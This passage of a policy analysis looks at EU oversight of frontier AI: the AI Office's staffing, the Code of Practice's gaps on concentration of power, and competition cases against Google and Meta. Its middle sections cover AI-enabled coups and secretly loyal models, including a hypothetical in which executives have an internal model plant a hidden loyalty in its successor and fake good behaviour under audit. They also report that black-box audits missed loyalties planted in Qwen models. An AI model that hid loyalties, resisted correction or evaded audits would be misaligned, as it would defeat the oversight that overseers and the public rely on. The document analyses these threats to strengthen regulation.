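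These three figures are similar, but none comes with a calculation of how many models, tests or cases each employee could handle. It's easier to judge whether the Office could reach them. Growing from 36 to 160 people in four years means a net gain of 31 a year. The entire Office grew by roughly 37 people a year between December 2024 and June 2026. If that rate continued, most of the added staff would have to work on supervising the most advanced models until 2030. The 40 posts planned for 2027 would be a good start if the Commission fills them, but not all of them will go to the safety unit.

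Even a unit of 160 would be slow if every letter to a company needed several layers of approval. According to Uuk's newsletter, Voss complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast developments.

### Dependence on the companies

A regulator with few people and little equipment may come to rely on the firms it supervises. Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue this in *Internet Policy Review*, after comparing the AI Act with the Code of Practice and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they see large technology companies becoming "co-stewards" of the rules. The companies help decide what a risk assessment or a safety practice should look like, and they own much of the computing power, cloud services and expertise that public authorities need. The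 researchers fear that this lets established firms shape how officials regulate them.

Signatories of the Code propose their own risk tiers, and they sit on a task force, chaired by the Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. An official who uses a commercial model to search test logs may be relying on a product made by the company under investigation or by a competitor. If that model missed signs of deception in another model, the official might never know.

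CircleID points out that the study interprets the system and doesn't show that companies have displaced the regulators. The Office still decides whether a company complies. The Commission's power to access models also reduces its dependence on the companies, and the panel gives it advice from outside them.

The access powers address the information problem well, because a company can no longer choose what the Office sees. They help less with computing power. Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, and until the Commission's own test environments are ready, its evaluators may have to use the company's machines. Expertise is the hardest problem, because so many testers learned their trade from these firms. Hiring from Google is much better than having nobody who understands Google's models, provided that the Commission enforces its conflict-of-interest rules. A larger staff would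 also help, because officials who don't have time to design their own test will probably accept the company's.

### What a small team can do

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the Office's task is more manageable than one might expect from the size of its staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a July 2026 letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on those companies and not wait for a major incident. Delescluse said early in 2026 that his unit was already in talks with most of these companies.

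If half of the unit's 40 people tested models in four teams of five, and each test took 20 business days, they could complete 44 tests in a year of 220 working days, or about four for each of ten companies. The Code's drafters consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations. The real number of tests would be lower, since the teams would also have to prepare them and write up the results, but it would still be enough to test each company's strongest model at least once a year.

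Since the companies write the safety arguments, a few good specialists can look for the weakest step in each one and demand the evidence behind it. For example, they could ask every developer how it knows that its model isn't recognising tests, and compare the answers. The companies can't make that comparison because they don't see their competitors' confidential reports.

Concentrating on a few companies and risks leaves fewer resources for others. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, and that headlines shouldn't determine what it supervises. Her warning matters for concentration of power, which rarely produces an incident as visible as a model breaking into another company's servers. A team of 40 that spends the winter investigating sandbox escapes will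 have little time to examine who controls the models that haven't escaped.

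## Can the AI Act stop AI from concentrating political power?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize political power. It deals with AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson et al. expect the main danger to come from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and they think even established democracies are at risk.

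Others have raised the same possibility. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviewed the literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It found two recurring claims about AGI's geopolitical effects: that AGI would change economic growth and military strength, and that it would shift power to individuals or to AI systems themselves.

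### How a small group could take power

Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but that AI systems loyal to a single person could replace them. They worry most about armed forces, because drones and robots could take orders from a small group and an army afraid of falling behind a rival might adopt them without adequate safeguards. Even without robot soldiers, a head of state could use AI to watch, censor and target opponents. After a coup, strikes would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

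A leader could also use a secretly loyal model, which works for one person or group and hides this from its other users and overseers. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from leaders inside AI projects. A chief executive whose AI systems had taken over the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal models were running inside the army. Engineers would not need to know about any of this, so they could not object to it.

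In some cases, exclusive access to the best models would be enough to seize power. An executive or official could cite security to restrict a company's strongest models to a few people, then use those models to hack into an army's existing drones and robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. They could also use AI to produce propaganda or find weaknesses in a constitution.

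*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) sets three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the loyalty as intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable and widely used enough to act on it.

Training a secret loyalty into a model could have side effects that expose it. When researchers trained models on insecure code, with no mention of values, the models began to say that AI should enslave humans. A model trained to favour one dictator might similarly start to support dictators in general and so reveal its loyalty. But two experiments that planted loyalties found no such spillover. Banerjee is least certain that a model could hide its loyalty, because developers can monitor its written reasoning and deny it private channels, which would be very hard to do to a human spy. He still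 expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, once AI can do AI research by itself and pass a loyalty on to its successors.

Davidson argued that preventing coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A reader on the forum LessWrong disagreed, replying that a coup could end the race to build stronger AI, and that this race causes much of the risk of an AI takeover. By this reasoning, a coup that was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover would prevent more harm than it caused if the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

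Davidson and colleagues answered that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power. Most humans would oppose the coup, so the plotters couldn't use many of them to check the AI, and the attempt itself would make an AI takeover easier. Davidson and colleagues accepted that some measures against coups could increase the risk from AI and that each measure needs separate scrutiny. This is less of a problem for disclosure and testing, the AI Office's main tools.

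### Where the Code of Practice falls short

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks, which include loss of control but not concentration of power. Concentration of power appears only in Appendix 1.1 of the safety chapter, in a list of examples that also includes risks to privacy, the environment and non-human welfare. A signatory draws on these examples when it lists the risks its model might pose, and then decides which of those risks are systemic.

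A coup fits the criteria for that decision quite well, because a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it is hard to reverse and a few people can set it off. Recital 110 of the AI Act also lists harm to democratic processes as a possible systemic risk. A careful company would therefore find it hard to leave out concentration of power, but a less careful one could write that its model can't yet help anyone seize a country and assess the risk no further. The company would have to describe its reasoning in the Model Report, so the Office could at least challenge it.

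A signatory that does recognise the risk can still apply a looser standard to it. Signatories must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, but for any other risk, Measure 4.1 lets them use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company might call the risk acceptable as long as its board was satisfied with its access controls. Signatories must also forecast when their models will reach the next tier, but only for risks with tiers. The Office could therefore learn when a company expects Heron, the hypothetical coding model, to automate AI research, but not when it expects Heron to be useful in a coup.

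Companies looking for a template won't find much more. METR's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based on the Code, mentions concentration of power in a sentence of examples, alongside critical infrastructure and economic security.

Secret loyalties may nevertheless fall under loss of control. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* anticipates the objection that a secret loyalty is just another hidden goal, a problem that safety researchers have studied for a decade. This overlap is useful to the AI Office because the Code lists both deception and resistance to goal modification as possible sources of loss of control. Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive three more months of legitimate training. The attacker therefore has to teach the model to resist correction, and to fake good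 behaviour when it suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. If the model covertly influenced ministers, that could also count as harmful manipulation, another of the Code's four specified risks.

Loss of control and concentration of power no longer overlap when a model is openly obedient. An executive who reserves the most capable model for personal use and orders it to plan a coup still controls it, as does a general whose drones all follow orders. The rules on loss of control could therefore cover many secret loyalties, but they largely miss exclusive access to capable models and the replacement of soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

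### A model that secretly favours its makers

Suppose Heron's developer uses an unreleased model, Kestrel, to train the models it sells. In March 2027 the chief executive and the head of research secretly tell Kestrel to make itself and the next version of Heron favour the two of them. The new Heron behaves normally for nearly all users. But when government officials ask it about AI policy or public contracts, it nudges them towards whatever helps the two executives. The company has signed the Code and plans to release the new Heron in June.

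The Model Report must specify how the company intends Heron to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank instructions and which topics it should refuse. The report must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. If the executives had written their preference into the prompt, the Office could read it.

A model can favour one person's opinions without any elaborate plot. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) mentions a publicly available frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This falls well short of secretly working for that person, but it shows why the Office should check how a model behaves as well as how the company describes it. In Heron's case, the preference is in the weights, while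 the specification describes the honest model the executives claim to have built. The disclosure duty means they have to lie in writing to hide the loyalty, which may help the Office prove a breach later but won't reveal the loyalty itself.

Outside evaluators might find a model's secret loyalty if they had enough access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested this on open Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. They then tried several black-box methods, in which auditors see only what a model writes. In one, they wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it. In another, an automated auditor questioned the model.

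Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured could hardly tell them from ordinary models. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection rates remained low overall. Monitoring the training data did reveal the loyalty.

The Qwen models are small by current standards, and a larger model might be easier to question or better at hiding a loyalty. Even so, Heron's evaluators would be wise to ask for its training data. Under the Code, evaluators should receive relevant training data, but only "as appropriate" for the risk and the test. The Code doesn't mention training data for evaluators who study Heron after release. If the company never identified concentration of power as a risk, it may not have asked anyone to look for a loyalty.

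The security commitments come closest to describing this case. Samwald and colleagues include senior management in their definition of insider threats. A signatory must check its training data for tampering, vet people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and limit how many people have direct access. But the company carries out these checks under its chief executive. Banerjee warns that senior executives can bypass monitoring and will be among the last people whom AI replaces. The commitments may also not apply in law, because they concern theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and the executives could argue that they had every right to give Kestrel instructions.

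The Code is meant to put someone in a position to question them. A signatory can meet its duty to allocate responsibility by giving a board committee, or another independent body, oversight of systemic risk. It must then also assign monitoring of that risk to at least one senior manager who doesn't run research or products. A determined risk officer could ask for Kestrel's training records, but might need the chief executive's support to get them. A board that owes its seats to the chief executive may not insist that the records be handed over.

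Someone might also report the plot, although there may be no engineer who knows about it, because Kestrel did the work. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about whistleblower protection, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. EU law separately protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who discovered Heron's loyalty would have to decide whether it was a systemic risk or a breach, which is harder because the Code doesn't name this kind of loyalty.

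The plot may be easiest to detect in the instructions to Kestrel. Banerjee argues that anyone who uses an AI researcher to plant a loyalty has to explain the task in fairly plain language. Investigators could therefore monitor what people write to the AI, which should be much easier to understand than the research it produces. The Code doesn't require signatories to keep those messages where executives can't delete them. If the messages still existed, the Office could demand them, but it would first need a reason to look.

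### How the Act limits governments

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to public authorities as well as companies, and several would hinder an aspiring autocrat. A government may not use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then penalise them in an unrelated part of life, for instance by refusing a nursery place to a protester's child. It may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on their personality profile. The Act also bans using biometric data to infer people's political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, with an exception for some police work.

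The ban on manipulation covers AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Heron's covert advice to officials might breach the ban, but investigators would struggle to prove significant harm from slightly biased answers. The ban would not normally cover openly argued propaganda, even if a government used AI to produce it on a vast scale.

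Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding kidnap victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The country must first pass a law that allows it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. The AI Act doesn't ban facial recognition searches of recorded footage, but its high-risk rules will cover them from December 2027. Until then, a government that films a demonstration and identifies the participants the next day must comply with data protection law, but not with those rules.

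National authorities enforce most of the bans. They can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The bans are therefore most useful while a country still has independent courts and regulators. A government that had already taken control of them could ignore the bans with little consequence, and the EU would have to use political tools outside the AI Act, such as suspending the country's voting rights.

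Article 2(3) leaves a larger gap by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act still covers ordinary policing and systems sold for both military and civilian use. But Davidson and colleagues worry most about military AI, and intelligence services do much of the surveillance that could help a government stay in power.

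The exclusion for these purposes refers to AI systems, not models. If an army built a drone controller on the commercial version of Heron, the Act wouldn't cover the controller, but the company would still have to give the Office a risk assessment for Heron. The Office could ask how the company had checked Heron for hidden loyalties before armed forces began to rely on it.

The Office would have much less influence over a secret government project abroad. Davidson and colleagues imagine such a project in the United States in 2030. Its director makes the country's military AI loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with robots. If nobody had placed the project's models on the EU market, the Office would have no clear authority over them.

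### What the Office could change without a new law

Signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they list their risks. The Office could therefore write to all of them, explain how a loyalty can pass from one model to the next, and expect each to address the danger in its next assessment. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The Office could state that humans have lost the ability to "reliably direct" a model if its official overseers don't know whom it serves. A company might object that its chief executive can still direct the model, but signatories to the Code have also agreed to interpret the chapter according to its purpose, which favours the Office's interpretation.

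The Office could also test models for secret loyalties itself. Every secret loyalty has a principal, so testers can check whether a model favours particular people. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 counting all technical insiders at frontier companies. Even a small team could test Heron for favouritism towards 25 people. The Qwen results suggest that a list of names won't be enough, so the Office should use its power to demand the weights and ask for the training data as well.

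Another method is to ask models from several companies the same question and investigate where Heron's advice differs, since one conspirator is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. Banerjee warns that this works only while rival models are about equally capable, and he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

A revised Code would take longer but would give companies clearer duties. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix with recommendations to the Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. The final safety chapter has no such appendix, but Article 56 of the AI Act still tasks the Office with encouraging reviews. A new version could require signatories to test for secret loyalties and to log instructions to internal research models in a record that no executive can alter alone. A company that disliked these duties could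 still withdraw from the Code.

Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to clearly cover models that a company never sells, or to make it an offence to build a secretly loyal model. They might also consider penalties for individuals. The Act's fines for model providers fall on the company, and a fine of 3% of turnover won't deter an executive who expects to control a country. Military AI would be harder still to regulate, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National parliaments would probably have to write their own rules on who may command it.

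### Should concentration of power be a fifth specified risk?

The simplest revision would be to add concentration of power to the four specified risks. One objection is that nobody knows how to measure it. Testers can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, but its usefulness in a coup also depends on the country's army and courts, and on who else has a similar model. Companies required to set measurable risk tiers might produce precise figures that mean very little. Hacker and colleagues report that critics already describe the Act's rules on systemic risk as "risk theatre", an appearance of control that leaves the actual risks uncertain.

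People also disagree about which concentrations of power are illegitimate. If an elected government used AI to replace half its civil service, its supporters would call this a reform, but its opponents might call it a power grab. Palumbo, a scholar cited by Hacker and colleagues, worries that the vague concept of systemic risk already delegates too much political discretion. The Commission also has its own political leaders. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that leaders might use the fear of a coup to install their allies as supervisors of AI companies.

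These are good reasons not to add the phrase "concentration of power" to the list and leave companies to interpret it, but they are much weaker objections to adding secret loyalties. Hardly anyone, whatever their politics, would defend a model that hides whom it works for. Researchers can also plant a loyalty in a model and count how often auditors find it, as they did in the Qwen experiment. A company could define one tier by whether auditors miss a planted loyalty when they can only question the model, and a higher tier by whether they still miss it when they also have the weights and training data.

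That would still not cover a model that openly obeys a few executives. To address this, the Code could require each signatory to tell the Office how far its best internal model is ahead of the one it sells, and how many people can use the internal model without safeguards. The Office could compare the answers across companies without deciding whose power is legitimate.

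## Can EU law limit the economic power of AI companies?

The EU has laws to stop companies from becoming too powerful in their markets, but the AI Act isn't one of them, and the AI Office doesn't enforce them. DG COMP, the Commission's competition department, investigates abuses of market power and reviews mergers. DG COMP and DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office, jointly enforce the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest digital platforms.

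### Where a few firms dominate

An AI company needs chips, data centres, a good model and a way to reach customers, and a few large firms have a strong position in each. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), says the industry regards Nvidia as the only adequate supplier of chips. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, which makes that view slightly too strong, but both are already very large cloud providers, so their chips do little to spread power.

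Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the world's cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Together, these three American firms had 63%. In Europe, Amazon has 30% of the market and Microsoft 25%, according to Commission data cited in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

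CERRE names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, all American, as the leading developers of frontier models, followed by smaller firms such as Mistral AI and DeepSeek. Google owns much of what it needs to build and sell its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on agreements with chip and cloud companies, some of which also invest in them.

Google also has a large advantage in reaching customers. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, and the marketing firm Dataiads puts Google's share of the European search market at roughly 90%. Meta's WhatsApp is another important route to customers. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through the app, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026).

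CERRE thinks the position of the leading model developers is less secure than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups a few years ago, and Hugging Face offers thousands of models, many of them free to download. If cheaper models become good enough for most jobs, AI could become a commodity that customers buy from whoever charges least. CERRE doesn't predict this, since only a few firms may ever afford the most advanced models. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and both have an interest in regulators believing that competition is healthy. Even if CERRE is right about models, the companies that own the phones and data centres could stay as powerful as they are now.

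### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Each designation covers particular services, such as Google Search or Android, and the company must follow a fixed list of duties for those services. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, compared with 3% for model providers under the AI Act.

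The law covers services such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but it has no category for AI models, so a company can't become a gatekeeper just by having the best model. The law affects AI mainly through the services that developers need to run their models or reach users.

The Digital Markets Act had its most direct effect on AI so far on 16 July 2026, when the Commission told Google how to comply with two of its duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that Google must give rival AI assistants access to Android features that Gemini already uses. From July 2027, people will be able to wake a rival assistant with a voice command and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app.

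From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that can search the web. A formula determines the price, and Google may check whether a recipient poses a serious risk to security or data protection before sharing the data. Both decisions are binding, but neither imposed a fine, because the Commission was specifying what Google must do rather than ruling on whether it had broken the law.

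The Commission reached these decisions in less than six months, which is fast for a competition regulator. But Android users will wait another year for the changes, and Gemini will keep its advantage on their phones until then.

The next decision is likely to concern cloud computing. In June, the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should become gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's numerical thresholds. One reason, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), is that AI tools and partnerships now play a decisive part in customers' choice of cloud service. On 30 November, CNA cited two unnamed sources as saying that a final decision was due within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply.

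The gatekeeper duties on data portability and interoperability could make it easier for an AI developer to leave its cloud provider. They wouldn't create new data centres, so a developer that left Amazon might move to Microsoft or Google. Microsoft has complained that the regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

### The €890 million Google fine was not about AI

A week after the Android decision, the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), this was the largest total penalty for any company under that law, exceeding the 2025 fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

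Google has to pay €460 million of the fine for giving its own services better positions in search results than similar services from other companies. The other €430 million is for restricting how app developers on Google Play could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

Neither breach concerned Google's AI products. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* lists the services in the search decision, which range from flights and hotels to a solitaire game. One, translation, runs on AI, but the Commission objected to its prominent position in the results, not the technology. The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, or AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions these two features only in stating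 that talks with Google about them will continue. Dataiads refers to a separate antitrust investigation into both.

The reasoning could still matter for AI. PPC Land points out that the Commission didn't have to prove that Google had harmed anyone, and that it looked at what two services do to judge whether they were similar. The Commission also decided that a feature built mainly from licensed data, such as Google's sports results, is a separate service from the search engine. AI Overviews are harder to classify because they draw on pages from across the web. Google could argue, as it did in this case, that a search result may take any form, including a direct answer.

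The €890 million fine is small for Google's parent, Alphabet. It is about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover of about €357 billion, or roughly 22 hours of revenue. The order for Google to change its behaviour matters more. If Google doesn't comply within 60 days, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million a day. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Google may appeal and that the US government opposes enforcement of the law against American companies.

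### Abuse of a dominant position

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from abusing a dominant position. Being dominant is legal. The Commission has to show that a company dominates a particular market and that it abused this position, for instance by cutting off competitors. The ban applies to any dominant company, so it can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when drafting the Digital Markets Act.

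The drawback is that these investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study for DG COMP cited by Kirkwood, and any court cases add to that. The Commission fined Google in 2018 over its terms for Android phone makers, but the EU's highest court did not uphold a fine, of about €4.1 billion, until 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). ChatGPT didn't exist when that case began, and a similar delay in an AI case could leave the winning complainants with no business to restore.

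The Commission can act sooner through interim measures, which are temporary orders it issues during an investigation. It must show that the company has probably broken the law and that competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. It rarely issues such orders. The one it gave Meta on 9 June 2026 was only the second under the current procedural rules, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

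Meta announced in October 2025 that it would ban rival AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface that businesses use to reach customers. The ban took effect in January, leaving Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which Commissioner Teresa Ribera called too high to be sustainable. The Commission therefore ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days.

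Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains why Meta's earlier decision to allow these assistants on WhatsApp helped the Commission. A dominant company that has never opened its service to rivals normally has to do so only if they can't compete without it. The standard is lower when the company withdraws access it has already given. A company that plans to promote its own assistant might therefore conclude that it's safer never to let rivals in.

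The Commission didn't use the Digital Markets Act because none of its duties applied. The Act requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant isn't a messaging service.

In October the Commission published the full order, which rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta has said it will challenge the order in court. There is some precedent for success, since judges suspended an earlier set of interim measures in 2001 and the Commission later withdrew them. If the order survives, it will last until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

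The EU's order to restore WhatsApp access makes it harder for Meta to use its power in messaging to gain power in AI, but it may do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers. Half of the complainants are American AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*.

### Mergers, and deals that avoid merger control

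Merger control is the only one of these tools that lets the Commission stop a company from gaining market power. Companies must notify the Commission of large deals and wait for approval. Under the main test, a deal counts as large if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have a turnover above €250 million in the EU. An AI start-up can have world-class researchers but almost no turnover, so its acquisition by a much larger company may not meet this test.

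A large company may also acquire a start-up's staff and technology without buying the start-up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid for a licence to its models. The Commission concluded that this amounted to a merger, because Microsoft had taken over everything that gave Inflection its place in the market. But the deal was too small for the Commission to review under the normal rules. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal anyway, but withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that member states can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The Commission then dropped the case.

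Investments are even harder to review, because merger control applies only if the investor gains lasting control over the other company. In 2024 the Commission decided that Microsoft hadn't gained such control over OpenAI, despite investing billions of dollars in it. The Commission could still use the rules on dominance and anti-competitive agreements to examine particular terms of an investment, such as a clause that forced a developer to use one company's cloud.

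Some countries have partly closed the gap by giving their authorities the power to call in smaller deals. Italy used this power when Nvidia sought to buy Run:ai, whose software helps customers share AI chips between tasks. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. If every member state had such a power, a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would be much less likely to escape review.

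### What the AI Office can contribute

The AI Office employs people who understand how models work, and competition officials need that knowledge. When Meta says that rival chatbots strain its systems, the Office's engineers can check whether the claim is plausible. When Google says that an outside assistant would endanger a phone's security, they can help determine whether the danger is real or just an excuse. The Office may also be able to judge whether a cheaper model is a realistic substitute for a leading one.

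The AI Office probably can't share everything it knows with DG COMP, the Commission's competition department. The AI Act protects companies' confidential information, and limits on how the Office may use what it collects would make it risky to give DG COMP a Model Report as evidence in an antitrust case. DG COMP would have to demand the documents under its own powers, though the Office could advise it on what to ask for.

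The Office also enforces a duty that directly helps smaller companies. Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. A small firm that makes accounting software with Heron, the invented coding model, could use good documentation to compare Heron with a competitor's model and prepare to switch. CERRE considers this kind of insight essential for ordinary businesses to treat AI as a commodity. But the AI Act doesn't oblige Heron's developer to keep selling to the firm or to charge a fair price.

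The Act also has lighter duties for some open models. If a provider publishes a model's weights and lets anyone use, change and share it under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the Office or for companies that build on the model. It still has duties on copyright and training content. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the exemption doesn't help the providers whose open models come closest to competing with the leaders. Excluding these models is reasonable on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open model once it is published, but it limits how far the exemption can spread power.

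### Easier to supervise, harder to confront

CERRE classifies AI policy by how much direct control the state has over AI, for example through regulation, and by how concentrated private power is, which the state can influence indirectly through competition law. With the AI Act alone, the EU would have strong state control and a few powerful companies. The Digital Markets Act and competition law move it towards more dispersed private power. CERRE recommends dispersing that power further, among many competing firms, and reducing state control to a moderate level.

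Concentration of power and the risk of losing control over AI affect each other. A regulator can watch a few companies more easily than many, but those few are better able to resist it. With its present staff, the AI Office's safety unit might test each developer's models about four times a year if there were ten developers, but only once if there were 40. However, if there were only three leading models, ordering one off the market could disrupt hospitals, banks and ministries across Europe. With 20 good alternatives, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model without much disruption, so it would be more likely to act.

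How serious this conflict is depends on what the EU makes more widely available. Opening WhatsApp and Android gives more companies a way to reach customers but creates no new frontier developers, so the Office has the same laboratories to watch. Making it easier to change cloud provider has a similar effect. More frontier developers would stretch the Office's staff and might intensify the race to release models early. Publishing the weights of a very capable model is the most difficult case, because the Office can supervise the original developer but not everyone who downloads and alters the model.

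The Android decision also has some bearing on loss of control. From July 2027, assistants from many companies will be able to act inside other apps on people's phones. The Commission included safeguards for privacy, device integrity and security, but a misbehaving agent with access to millions of phones could do more damage than one confined to a chat window. Before the change takes effect, the AI Office could check how developers have assessed that risk.

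CERRE's case for combining dispersed power with light control is less convincing for the most capable models. CERRE favours this combination because it leaves room for unexpected innovation, but it acknowledges in a footnote that many competing AI systems could interact in ways nobody predicted. This is close to what people who worry about loss of control fear.

Strong control over many companies can also be more attractive than the paper makes it look. The paper describes that corner of the diagram as private firms serving the state, with China as the main example. But Europe has thousands of banks that compete under strict supervision without being instruments of the state. The EU could likewise keep firm control of the few models with systemic risk and use competition law to open up everything around them.

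### Do compliance costs protect the largest firms?

Critics of the AI Act argue that it strengthens the companies it is supposed to restrain. Lawyers, testers and security staff cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a safety programme cost €10 million a year, it would take 0.03% of turnover at a company with €30 billion and 10% at one with €100 million. CERRE argues that companies that buy AI are also at a disadvantage, because developers know the Act well while manufacturers that add AI to their machines have to learn an unfamiliar law. The Digital Omnibus should help these manufacturers by giving more weight to the product-safety rules they already know.

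Defenders of the Act reply that its heaviest duties fall on very few companies. Estimates of the number of providers of models with systemic risk usually range from 5 to 15, and most of these providers spend far more on computing than on compliance. Other model providers mainly have duties on documentation and copyright. A firm that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't become a provider, because the Commission's guidelines count it as one only if its own training uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

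The reply holds for today's leaders, but is weaker for a newcomer that has only just reached the threshold of 10^25 operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a training run of that size would take around 7 million chip-hours and cost about €14 million at €2 an hour. The developer would also have to pay for researchers and failed experiments, but a €10 million safety programme would still be a large part of its budget. As chips get cheaper, smaller and smaller companies will be able to reach the threshold.

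The Act provides some relief by letting a provider above the threshold try to convince the Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and by giving small companies simplified ways to comply. The Commission could also raise the threshold to spare newcomers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, and individually designate any unusually dangerous model below it. To identify such models, the AI Office would have to find out what smaller developers' models can do without making every developer pay for a full safety assessment.

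## Do EU rules change how AI is built outside Europe?

Most companies that develop the most capable models are American or Chinese, and they do that work mainly in their home countries. The AI Act still applies to them if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* shows.

Under the European Commission's broad interpretation, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through a download, cloud service, app or API. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the company's Irish subsidiary as the EU provider of its models with systemic risk. The subsidiary's directors oversee those risks for EU purposes, although OpenAI's main laboratories are in the United States.

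The duties also cover work done long before a sale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first major stage of training. If Heron's developer wants to sell the model in Europe in June, it may have to account for training done in an American data centre the previous autumn.

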